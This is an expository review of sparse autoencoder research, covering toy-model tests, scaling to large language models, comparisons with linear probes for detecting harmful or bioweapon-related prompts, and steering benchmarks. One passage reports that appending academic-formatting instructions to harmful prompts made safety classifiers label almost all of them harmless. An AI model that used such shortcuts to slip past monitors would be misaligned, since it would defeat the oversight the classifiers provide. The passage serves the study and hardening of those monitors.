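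Sharkey, Braun and Millidge scored the learned dictionary by its mean maximum cosine similarity with the true features. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each true feature t, they found the most similar learned direction d, and then averaged over all G true features:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(d_j, t_g)

Suppose the true features are the triangle's directions, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the autoencoder learns directions at 0, 120 and 270 degrees. The best matches are 1, 1 and cos 30° ≈ 0.87, which average to a score of about 0.96. Adding useless or duplicate latents would not lower the score, because it only measures whether the true features are in the dictionary.

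With suitable settings, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely. When the dictionary had as many latents as there were true features, penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked. Dictionaries up to eight times that size also did well, but larger ones needed larger penalties. With too small a penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well and still miss the true features. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) and other later work reproduced the main result.

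Someone working on a real model has no true features to compare with, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for other signs of good settings. They found three in the toy data:

- Latents that never activated began to appear once the dictionary or the penalty was too large.
- Over a range of good penalties, the reconstruction error hardly changed.
- Dictionaries of different sizes agreed most closely when the smaller one was the right size and had the right penalty.

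Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then trained autoencoders on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, and the results looked quite different from those on toy data. Even dictionaries with about 100,000 latents had no inactive ones, the error did not clearly indicate the right dictionary size, and the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. They said they could not be sure their settings were right, and worried that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models. Sharkey later suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

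### What the toy data took for granted

The toy data met several conditions that a language model might not:

- Every activation was an exact sum of feature directions, with no noise.
- Each feature had one fixed direction. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thought that a real feature might instead be spread over a range of directions.
- The directions were random, so no feature was more complex than another, and none was a special case of another.
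- Features switched on independently. The researchers had tried to make some of them occur together, but their procedure only changed how common each feature was.
- All features had strengths in the same range.
- There were only twice as many features as dimensions.

Independence illustrates why these conditions matter. Suppose two perpendicular features often appear together, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 when both appear. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so merging them lowers the penalty. The autoencoder might therefore learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle".

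*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reported that autoencoders trained on the activations of small networks learned combinations of features rather than the individual ones, whatever the penalty or learning rate. The problem largely persisted even when 75% of the training examples showed the true features one at a time. Synthetic benchmarks with more realistic relationships between features, such as SynthSAEBench, came later.

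The 2022 test showed that if activations are sparse sums of fixed, independently occurring directions, a sparse autoencoder with the right penalty and a large enough dictionary can find those directions. Researchers hoped that language models were similar enough to the toy data for the latents to be the model's own features, and that a full list of those features would eventually support claims about safety. The toy data could not test either hope. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, cited the toy result as evidence that the method can recover ground truth. They described their work as a possible step towards "enumerative safety", the dream of guaranteeing from a complete list of features that a model will not behave dangerously.

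### From Pythia to GPT-4

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, mostly studied two open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training an autoencoder for one of these models took less than an hour on one graphics processor, far less computation than training the language model itself.

Many latents seemed to have clear meanings. One was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". The researchers also tried to change the model's answer on the indirect-object task by replacing the values of selected latents. This took fewer replacements than using directions from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most.

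But the autoencoders also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so this was a large loss for a single layer. They also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no obvious best setting. They took this as some evidence that the model's activations, unlike the toy data, may have no single correct breakdown into features.

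Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer language model with 512 neurons because they thought it would have fewer true features and make each latent's effect on the output easy to calculate. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

Bricken and colleagues examined a few of these latents in detail. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and a second network, trained from a different random starting point, had a very similar latent. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked latents that were easy to analyse. They took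 no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

In May 2024, a year and a half after the work on toy data, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Sonnet was near the frontier, the middle-sized model in a family that Anthropic was offering to customers. They trained dictionaries of one million, four million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the middle layer. The interpretable latents included ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and for sycophantic praise.

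OpenAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4's activations, using a design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents and so needs no penalty on their strength. The reconstruction error fell predictably as they used more computing power. However, the curve they fitted levels off at a normalised error of 0.09, which suggests that part of the activations would remain unexplained however much they used.

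Also in 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. This made it much easier for outsiders to test whether sparse autoencoders were useful, though on smaller models than Claude or GPT-4, whose activations they cannot read.

### Scores that replaced ground truth

None of these projects could compute a mean maximum cosine similarity with the true features. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working but found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they relied on reading the latents, checking how often they were active, and measuring reconstruction error. They also kept using toy models, which they called "crucial to our early progress".

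By 2024 there were two common numerical scores. One, called L0, is the average number of latents active on a token. The other, loss recovered, measures how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

Here each L is the model's prediction loss, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look good. The rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 that Cunningham and colleagues found corresponds to a rise in loss from 3.22 to 3.69. If zeros had raised the loss to a hypothetical 10, loss recovered would be 93%.

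Neither score measures whether the latents mean anything, so researchers also rated how interpretable they were. Cunningham and colleagues automated this by showing GPT-4 passages on which a latent was active and asking it to describe the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on other passages, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real values. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, the best scored 0.57 for a description that mentioned the number 5, and the worst scored −0.11 for "actions performed by a subject or object".

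On average, the latents scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in the early layers but shrank with depth, and was small in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoders or the automated ratings caused the decline, because latents in late layers are often best explained by their effect on the output, which the rating procedure did not measure.

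Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed a sparse autoencoder that needed about half as many active latents as the standard one for a similar quality of reconstruction, but its latents were not clearly easier to understand. Human raters, who in most cases did not know which design a latent came from, judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They rated the new design's latents 0.13 higher for interpretability on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

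A more serious doubt came from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which found that common quality scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. Saliency maps had similarly looked convincing on an untrained image classifier. The tests that Bricken and colleagues ran on the Arabic latent are harder to dismiss, because they showed that removing it affected the trained model's predictions as expected. But such tests covered only a few hand-picked latents. After the 2023 papers, Sharkey thought that sparse autoencoders probably did not find the features that matter most to how a network functions, and that their latents were probably too fine-grained.

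Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried going back to constructed models. It wrote in April 2024 that research on sparse autoencoders was slow in language models and lacked ground truth, so simpler models would be a natural place to do it. The team tried Tracr transformers, but found it hard to compress them without changing the algorithm they ran. It also tried one of the networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* and judged it "too toy" to stand in for a language model.

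Researchers ultimately wanted to know whether the latents would help with downstream tasks. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that there was no agreed way to measure this, and used human interpretability as a plausible substitute.

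## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes, 2024 to 2025

Detecting a known concept in a prompt was one of the first practical tasks on which researchers compared sparse autoencoders with a serious baseline. A developer who wants to know whether a user is asking for help with a weapon can train a linear probe directly on the model's activations, or pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder and train the same sort of classifier on its latents. Both methods need labelled examples, but the second also needs an autoencoder, which takes far more compute to train than a probe, so it is worthwhile only if the latents improve the classifier in some way.

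### Why researchers expected a few latents to generalise better

Almost nobody expected sparse autoencoder latents to beat dense probes on data that resemble the training set. A dense probe uses every dimension of the activations and fits all its weights to the labels, while the latents come from an autoencoder trained without them.

The hope was that latents would do better on unfamiliar data. In their March 2025 research update, Smith and colleagues describe three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn:

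- Noise is peculiar to the training examples and is no help even on new examples from the same source.
- Spurious correlations hold throughout that source but not elsewhere.
- True signal predicts the concept everywhere.

With enough data, a probe stops fitting noise. Its performance out of distribution then depends on how much it relies on true signal rather than spurious correlations.

A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has about 3,500 weights, so it can give a little weight to many accidental properties of the training prompts. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and the autoencoder has a clean latent for each, then a probe limited to a handful of latents would pick those and leave out the accidental properties. The argument therefore depends on the target being simple, the autoencoder having found the right concepts, and the accidental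 properties not having equally good latents.

The first results were encouraging. In October 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to bioweapons. The experiments used an 18-layer language model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and took each latent's highest value in the prompt. Classifiers built on latents did as well as those built on raw activations, or slightly better, on synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on prompts written by people in the Sonnet experiment.

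Latents had their largest advantage on synthetic prompts that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. On these prompts, the latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, apparently on the smaller model. Bricken and colleagues still described raw activations as a strong baseline and the better choice for anyone who mainly cares about accuracy.

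### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues chose their task partly because they thought it would suit sparse autoencoders. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset, and put some of them inside jailbreaks or innocuous instructions. This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples.

The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples used new jailbreaks and innocuous instructions, as well as prompts from other datasets, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. A harmful request counted as harmful even if the jailbreak got the model to comply.

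The researchers read the activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes worked most reliably. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope.

A dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about five or more latents closed most of the gap. With around 20 latents, they could fit the training set and were nearly perfect on the validation set, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on out-of-distribution prompts. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting sparse probes to do slightly worse than the dense probe on familiar data and better out of distribution.

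Smith and colleagues wondered whether the autoencoders were at fault. DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. The researchers finetuned them on chat data and also trained new ones on it from scratch, and the two approaches helped about equally. Finetuning closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the probe out of distribution.

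Further changes made no significant difference. The researchers reset some of the latents before finetuning, in case the old ones already represented other concepts. They also added the prompts from the probing task to the autoencoder's training data, which should have made a latent for harmful intent easier to learn.

The dense probe scored 0.999, so this experiment could show that latents were worse but left almost no room to show that they were better. A harder task would have tested the original prediction more fairly, but people care about this one, and Smith and colleagues had expected it to be difficult for the dense probe too.

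### What the reconstruction left out

Limiting a probe to 20 latents handicaps it, so the sparse results alone cannot show whether the autoencoder had lost anything important. Smith and colleagues therefore trained ordinary dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation. An activation x is the sum of its reconstruction x̂ and an error e, which means that a dense probe's score has two parts:

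w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A probe on the reconstruction has no access to the error. It can use any number of latents, so a lower score than a probe on the original activations suggests that the error contained something useful. The table gives this loss in performance.

| Autoencoder | Training set | Test set, same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
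| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it was about 27 times as large for the original autoencoder, enough to lower an AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, compared with one in 1,000 at 0.999.

The likely explanation is that HarmBench and Alpaca prompts differ in many ways, and the reconstruction preserves plenty of these differences. Fewer of them are useful on new datasets and new jailbreaks, and the autoencoder seems to discard some of the information needed there. Testing the autoencoder only on new prompts from the same source would have suggested that it lost almost nothing.

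Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that, on Claude 3 Sonnet, classifiers trained on the error alone did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents. Where the latents did worse than raw activations, adding the error closed the gap. They suggested that the penalty on latent strengths might be responsible, since it makes the strengths too small and leaves part of each latent's contribution in the error. The Gemma Scope autoencoders penalize the number of active latents rather than their strength, so this probably does not explain DeepMind's result.

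### Adding latent probes to a set of baselines

Smith and colleagues stressed that a single task is weak evidence. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions ranged from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, taken only at the last token of each text.

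To build a latent probe, the researchers ranked the latents by how differently they behaved on the two classes:

difference for latent i = |average of fᵢ on "yes" examples − average of fᵢ on "no" examples|

The researchers kept the top 16 or top 128 autoencoder features and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five baselines applied to the raw activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

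Kantamneni and colleagues mainly tested whether a practitioner who already had the five baselines would benefit from adding latent probes. They trained every available method, selected the one with the best validation score, and recorded its test score. They did this with and without latent probes and compared the results. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, with the latent probe as the new arrow. Adding a latent probe can hurt the result. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, while a latent probe scores 0.91 and 0.88, the practitioner would pick the latent probe and get a test score 0.01 lower.

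With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected as much, and went on to conditions in which a dense probe might struggle:

- For scarce data, they used between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- For class imbalance, between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
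- For distribution shift, they changed the test examples of eight datasets, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

Latent probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Validation data are misleading under label noise and distribution shift, so the researchers compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression in those conditions. The latent probe did worse on average in both.

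The selection procedure has a weakness when there are only a few training examples, because several methods often get a perfect validation score and the researchers broke ties in favour of the latent probe. Offering several latent probes at once also makes it more likely that the procedure picks one that has overfitted. But the direct comparison between the best latent probe and the best baseline avoids this problem, and the baseline did better in every condition.

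The team repeated the experiments, except for distribution shift, on Llama 3.1 8B. The results were similar, though latents did well on a few more datasets. The team also used the smaller Gemma 2 2B to compare eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs may have been slightly better for probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though developers had improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity over that period.

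The two negative studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worked on both, and both studies relied mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and on Gemma Scope. Other researchers, Wu and colleagues, reached a similar result on Gemma 2 2B. They tested 500 concepts, and four baselines, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did, according to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025).

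### How the early wins disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels published a more hopeful version a few months before the paper. On about 60 datasets, they found that probes on autoencoder latents had an advantage when training data were scarce or mislabelled, and they recommended adding them to a practitioner's toolkit. They explain why they changed their minds in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They had wanted autoencoders to win, but several times they found a promising result that disappeared once they tried hard to find a better baseline.

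Part of the problem was that the researchers counted wins by test score. Latent probes scored highest on some very noisy datasets, but a practitioner has to choose a method before knowing the test scores. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably predict which method would be better. If two methods are equally good and their scores vary by chance, each will win on about half the datasets. Counting those wins makes the new method seem to help half the time, even though having it as an option does not improve results.

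A second promising result came from an unfair comparison, in which the latent probes had access to every token and the baselines only to the last. When both used only the last token, latent probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the latent probes used each latent's highest value across all tokens, as Bricken and colleagues had done, they beat the last-token baselines on 19.6%.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that also reads every token:

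score = a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + … + a_T(v · x_T)

a_t = exp(q · x_t) / [exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · x_T)]

Here x_t is the activation at token t. Training sets two lists of weights: v, which works like an ordinary probe, and q, which sets how much each token counts. Suppose a text has three tokens for which v · x is 0.1, 3 and 0.2, and q · x is 0, 2 and 0. The token weights a are then about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the score is about 2.4. Applying v to the last token alone would give 0.2. When this baseline was included and each method could use either the last token or all of them, the win rate of latent probes fell to 8.7%.

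Bricken and colleagues had compared their latents with a weaker multi-token baseline, the highest value of each raw activation dimension across the prompt. Individual dimensions usually have no meaning by themselves, so there is little reason to expect their highest values to be informative, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this baseline worked poorly. They also point out that the Anthropic result came from a single task, which might be one of the few on which latents perform better. They could not check this because they had no access to the data.

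Better baselines probably do not explain every disagreement. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They discuss another positive result on Gemma models, from a paper that compared latent classifiers only with last-token baselines. They agree that baseline choice matters, because Kantamneni and colleagues showed it within one study. But they argue that explaining the difference between the two papers would require matching the models, data, choice of latents and classifiers, which nobody had done.

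### Why the sparse probes generalised badly

A latent with a clear meaning can still fail on new data. One of the 113 tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the autoencoder had a latent that seemed to represent that phrase, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tested the latent on the phrase itself in 15 other languages. It activated most strongly on the English phrase and did not activate on the French one.

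The autoencoder probably did worse than logistic regression on the translated sentences because its training text was mostly English. Logistic regression used the model's raw activations, so those activations contained information about living rooms that was less tied to English. The higher score that Bricken and colleagues got on translated prompts is therefore harder to generalise, since it may depend on what text an autoencoder was trained on.

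The researchers also tested whether spurious latents caused the poor results under distribution shift. For three tasks with such results, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes and had a language model describe each one. OpenAI's o1 model then ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task, with instructions to rank latents lower if they seemed spurious. If spurious latents were the main problem, dropping the lowest-ranked ones should have restored most of the lost performance.

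Using only the most relevant latent instead of all eight raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. The third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, seemed to require all eight. The gains were small compared with the probes' loss in performance, so spurious latents were at most a minor cause of that loss. The latent descriptions were not fully reliable. In the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last, but it did slightly better on the French sentences (0.65) than the latent for living rooms.

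Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations for their result and guessed that more than one was true. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect set of latents would not give a good sparse probe. Or it may be simple, but the autoencoder learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Spurious patterns might also have latents as good as those for the true signal, so there would be no reason to expect a sparse probe to use the true signal instead. The loss on the reconstruction is direct evidence that some relevant information was missing, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

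*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on datasets left out of training, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B and an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. Classifiers built on the autoencoder's latents also relied on shortcuts specific to particular datasets.

### Finding mistakes in datasets

The latents made poor classifiers but helped reveal problems in the data. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues found that the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They corrected this and several other formatting differences before running the final comparison. They were not sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data by hand.

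This complicates the main result, because the dense probe also benefited from the data cleaning. If it had been trained on the original data, it might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts. The comparison therefore understates what the latents contributed to the project.

Bricken and colleagues found a more dangerous shortcut in their bioweapons data. One of the latents that counted most strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or a request for italics. In the synthetic training prompts, such instructions appeared mainly in harmless requests. The researchers wrote three endings in that style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the latent classifier and the classifier on raw activations labelled almost all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless. When the researchers instead looked for a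 weakness using the raw dimensions with the largest weights, they arrived at endings like "Thanks so much for your help!", which caused far fewer misclassifications.

Single raw dimensions are a weak baseline here as well. Kantamneni and colleagues instead used the whole direction of a trained probe as their baseline. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a sparse autoencoder latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, and they discovered that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. At Nanda's suggestion, they then ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over millions of tokens of unrelated text. It scored highest on punctuation, which would have led them to the same discovery.

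Their most striking case was CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent responded to ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences that CoLA labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". The researchers had three large language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority verdict. By that standard, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong, compared with 13% in an earlier check by human judges.

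On the sentences that CoLA had mislabelled, the single latent was right more often than logistic regression on the raw activations, as one would expect from a classifier too simple to learn the errors in its training data. However, the two were about equally accurate on the whole set of corrected labels, which implies that the latent did worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly. Logistic regression could also be used to find the mislabelled sentences.

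Kantamneni and Engels still saw a practical advantage for autoencoders. Finding these problems took much less effort with latents than with the baseline, because public websites already offer descriptions and examples for each Gemma Scope latent. The latents also separate several directions. A probe gives only one, so its high-scoring tokens might not reveal a shortcut that was only the second or third most important thing a classifier relied on. The researchers thought a test of how much people could find out in a limited time might favour autoencoders.

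Smith and colleagues add that the autoencoder can come from a different model than the one a team plans to monitor, since the aim is to learn about the data. The team could use an open model such as Gemma 2 to clean a dataset before training a probe on a larger model.

### Whether a perfect autoencoder would have won

After the harmful-intent study, Smith's team gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Marks thought they were drawing the wrong lesson from the probing experiments. In an exchange with Nanda, he argued that even with a perfect autoencoder, one with an understandable latent for every concept, a sparse probe might not generalise much better than a dense one. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than how good the autoencoder was.

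Marks concluded that the result should count against interpretability more broadly. A linear probe used only as a classifier gives its user no understanding of the model, so he regarded it as a baseline from outside interpretability. If such a probe solves the problem, methods based on understanding are less necessary for that kind of task. He also thought there had never been much reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

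Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason for the team's change of direction. Attempts at other downstream tasks, such as unlearning, had also failed, and researchers kept finding flaws in the autoencoders, including missing concepts and latents that merge several concepts. The successes seemed niche or contrived to him, except in discovering things nobody had thought to look for. He argued that good uses for autoencoders should not be so hard to find if they were a large advance.

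Nanda would have been happy with latent probes that were slightly worse than dense ones, but a large gap suggested to him that the autoencoder had not found the right concept. Harmful intent may not be a real concept inside the model, or the autoencoder may be bad at finding it. Either way, autoencoders are less useful for a task developers need to do.

Other readers thought the comparison was unfair. One objected that a supervised probe is nearly the ideal tool for finding a concept already defined by labelled examples. An autoencoder learns its latents without those labels, and the latents contain less information than the original activations. The model might also use a concept close to harmful intent but slightly different from what the labellers had in mind. A good autoencoder would score worse for finding the model's version, which is arguably what an interpretability researcher should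 want. This reader suggested testing the methods on predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

A commenter on the work by Kantamneni and Engels gave more reasons why even an ideal autoencoder could do worse than a dense probe. The experiments used the same layer for every task, and the model might not represent the relevant concept as a direction at that layer. Some tasks might also need a combination of hundreds of concepts, more than the 128 latents that the autoencoder probe could use. In both cases, a dense probe can add up many weak clues. According to the reply, using one layer favoured the baselines somewhat but probably did not make a big difference.

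The information argument is not conclusive by itself, because having less information can improve generalisation if the missing part is misleading. That possibility was the reason for trying sparse probes, but in DeepMind's experiment the missing information was helpful.

When an autoencoder performs poorly, constructed data can show whether the autoencoder is flawed or the task is unsuitable, because the target can be a single known feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe on synthetic activations for each of the 4,096 most common features. They scored the probes and autoencoders by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The probes averaged 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. A perfect autoencoder would have a latent for each of these features and would score 1, so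 the gap must come from flaws in the autoencoder.

This supports Nanda's view that current autoencoders miss concepts that are present in the model. It does not refute Marks, because the training and test data came from the same distribution, and harmful intent may be nothing like a single feature. Smith and colleagues had already conceded much of Marks's point in their original post, where they wrote that they had become less sure whether even an optimal autoencoder should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data.

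*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studied generalisation by training linear probes and sparse autoencoders on some combinations of known features and testing them on others. Both methods failed on the unseen combinations. When features share dimensions, a straight boundary can separate the combinations in the training data and still misclassify new ones. The dense probe's near-perfect result on harmful intent therefore does not guarantee that linear probes will generalise to every kind of new data.

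Marks did accept one kind of probing experiment as a fair test, in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. The experiment in which o1 ranked latents by their descriptions was similar, but used a language model instead of a person. The ranking improved scores on two of three tasks by a few hundredths.

### A case where latents won, and a narrower claim

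*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), from the company Goodfire, reports the clearest later result in favour of latent probes. It describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. To avoid training on customers' private data, the developers trained the system's classifiers only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. The classifiers take as input the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model running alongside the agent.

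Probes on sparse autoencoder latents found a larger share of the private information in real messages than probes on raw activations, including those that could use every token. As the original argument for sparse features had predicted, the latent probes' advantage was largest under the biggest change in data, from synthetic to real messages. Rakuten put the latent probes into use.

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, was surprised by the result and offered several explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The task was to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, and the autoencoder's training data had included Japanese. The autoencoder also had only eight latents per activation dimension, where earlier work had mostly used 32, so it may have been less prone to splitting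 one concept among many latents. On English-only data from the training distribution, probes on latents did not beat probes on raw activations. The study differed from earlier ones in several ways at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

However, a smaller language model finetuned for the task matched the latent probes in how many items it found with exactly the right boundaries, and it found more when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes have an advantage over that model because developers can cheaply add new ones for other tasks, without retraining or risking the performance of the existing ones.

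Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders on different grounds. They observe that the negative results all concern known concepts, which someone specifies in advance and which can be detected in many other ways. The positive results mostly concern unknown concepts, such as which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. Researchers cannot train a linear probe to find these properties because they have no labels for them. On this view, a researcher could accept every result in the probing studies and still use autoencoders to generate hypotheses.

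That is a much smaller claim than the one behind "enumerative safety", which required a complete and accurate list of the model's features. In the discussion with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers compared sparse autoencoders to clustering and other standard ways of exploring unlabelled data. Marks agreed and said he had always treated them that way, but that people who had counted on something more complete did need to revise their views substantially. The DeepMind researcher also doubted whether autoencoders generated hypotheses better than the alternatives, some of which need neither access to a model's internals nor compute-intensive training beforehand.

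## Sparse autoencoders for steering, unlearning and removing bias, 2024 to 2026

The classification experiments used only how strongly a sparse autoencoder's latents activated. Each latent also has a direction, which a developer can use as a steering vector to change what the model writes. Linear probes compete less with sparse autoencoders at steering, because a direction that separates two kinds of text does not necessarily control the model's output. But developers already have other ways to change that output, including prompting and finetuning.

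To steer with latent i, a researcher sets its strength to a chosen value α, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. The decoder only adds up directions, so this is the same as

x_new = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

where fᵢ is the latent's original strength and dᵢ its direction. If the strength was 2 and α is 10, the activation moves 8 units along dᵢ. In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers turned to the bridge.

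An experiment on a constructed model had already suggested that steering with sparse autoencoders would not always work. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes autoencoders trained on a small model of an artificial language. In this language, the input determines how many expressions the model still has to write, but fixing a latent at various values did not change how many it wrote.

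### AxBench

Wu and colleagues tested steering on a much larger scale in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B's chat version, and each concept came with a Gemma Scope latent that was supposed to represent it. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while working in the concept. Another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

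score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A method therefore has to steer strongly enough to include the concept but not so strongly that it produces gibberish.

For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. The other baselines learned from example texts for each concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, list these scores from AxBench:

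| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (finetuning that edits activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (finetuning that adds a few weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents. Even the difference in means, a simple steering vector made from contrasting texts, scored higher than they did. But the latents needed no examples of the concept, an advantage the table doesn't show.

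### Choosing latents by what they change

Arad and colleagues thought Wu and colleagues had used the wrong latents. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text that activates it, which may reveal little about its effect on the output. One latent in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no noticeable effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". When another latent, which promoted the word "hair", was turned up, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

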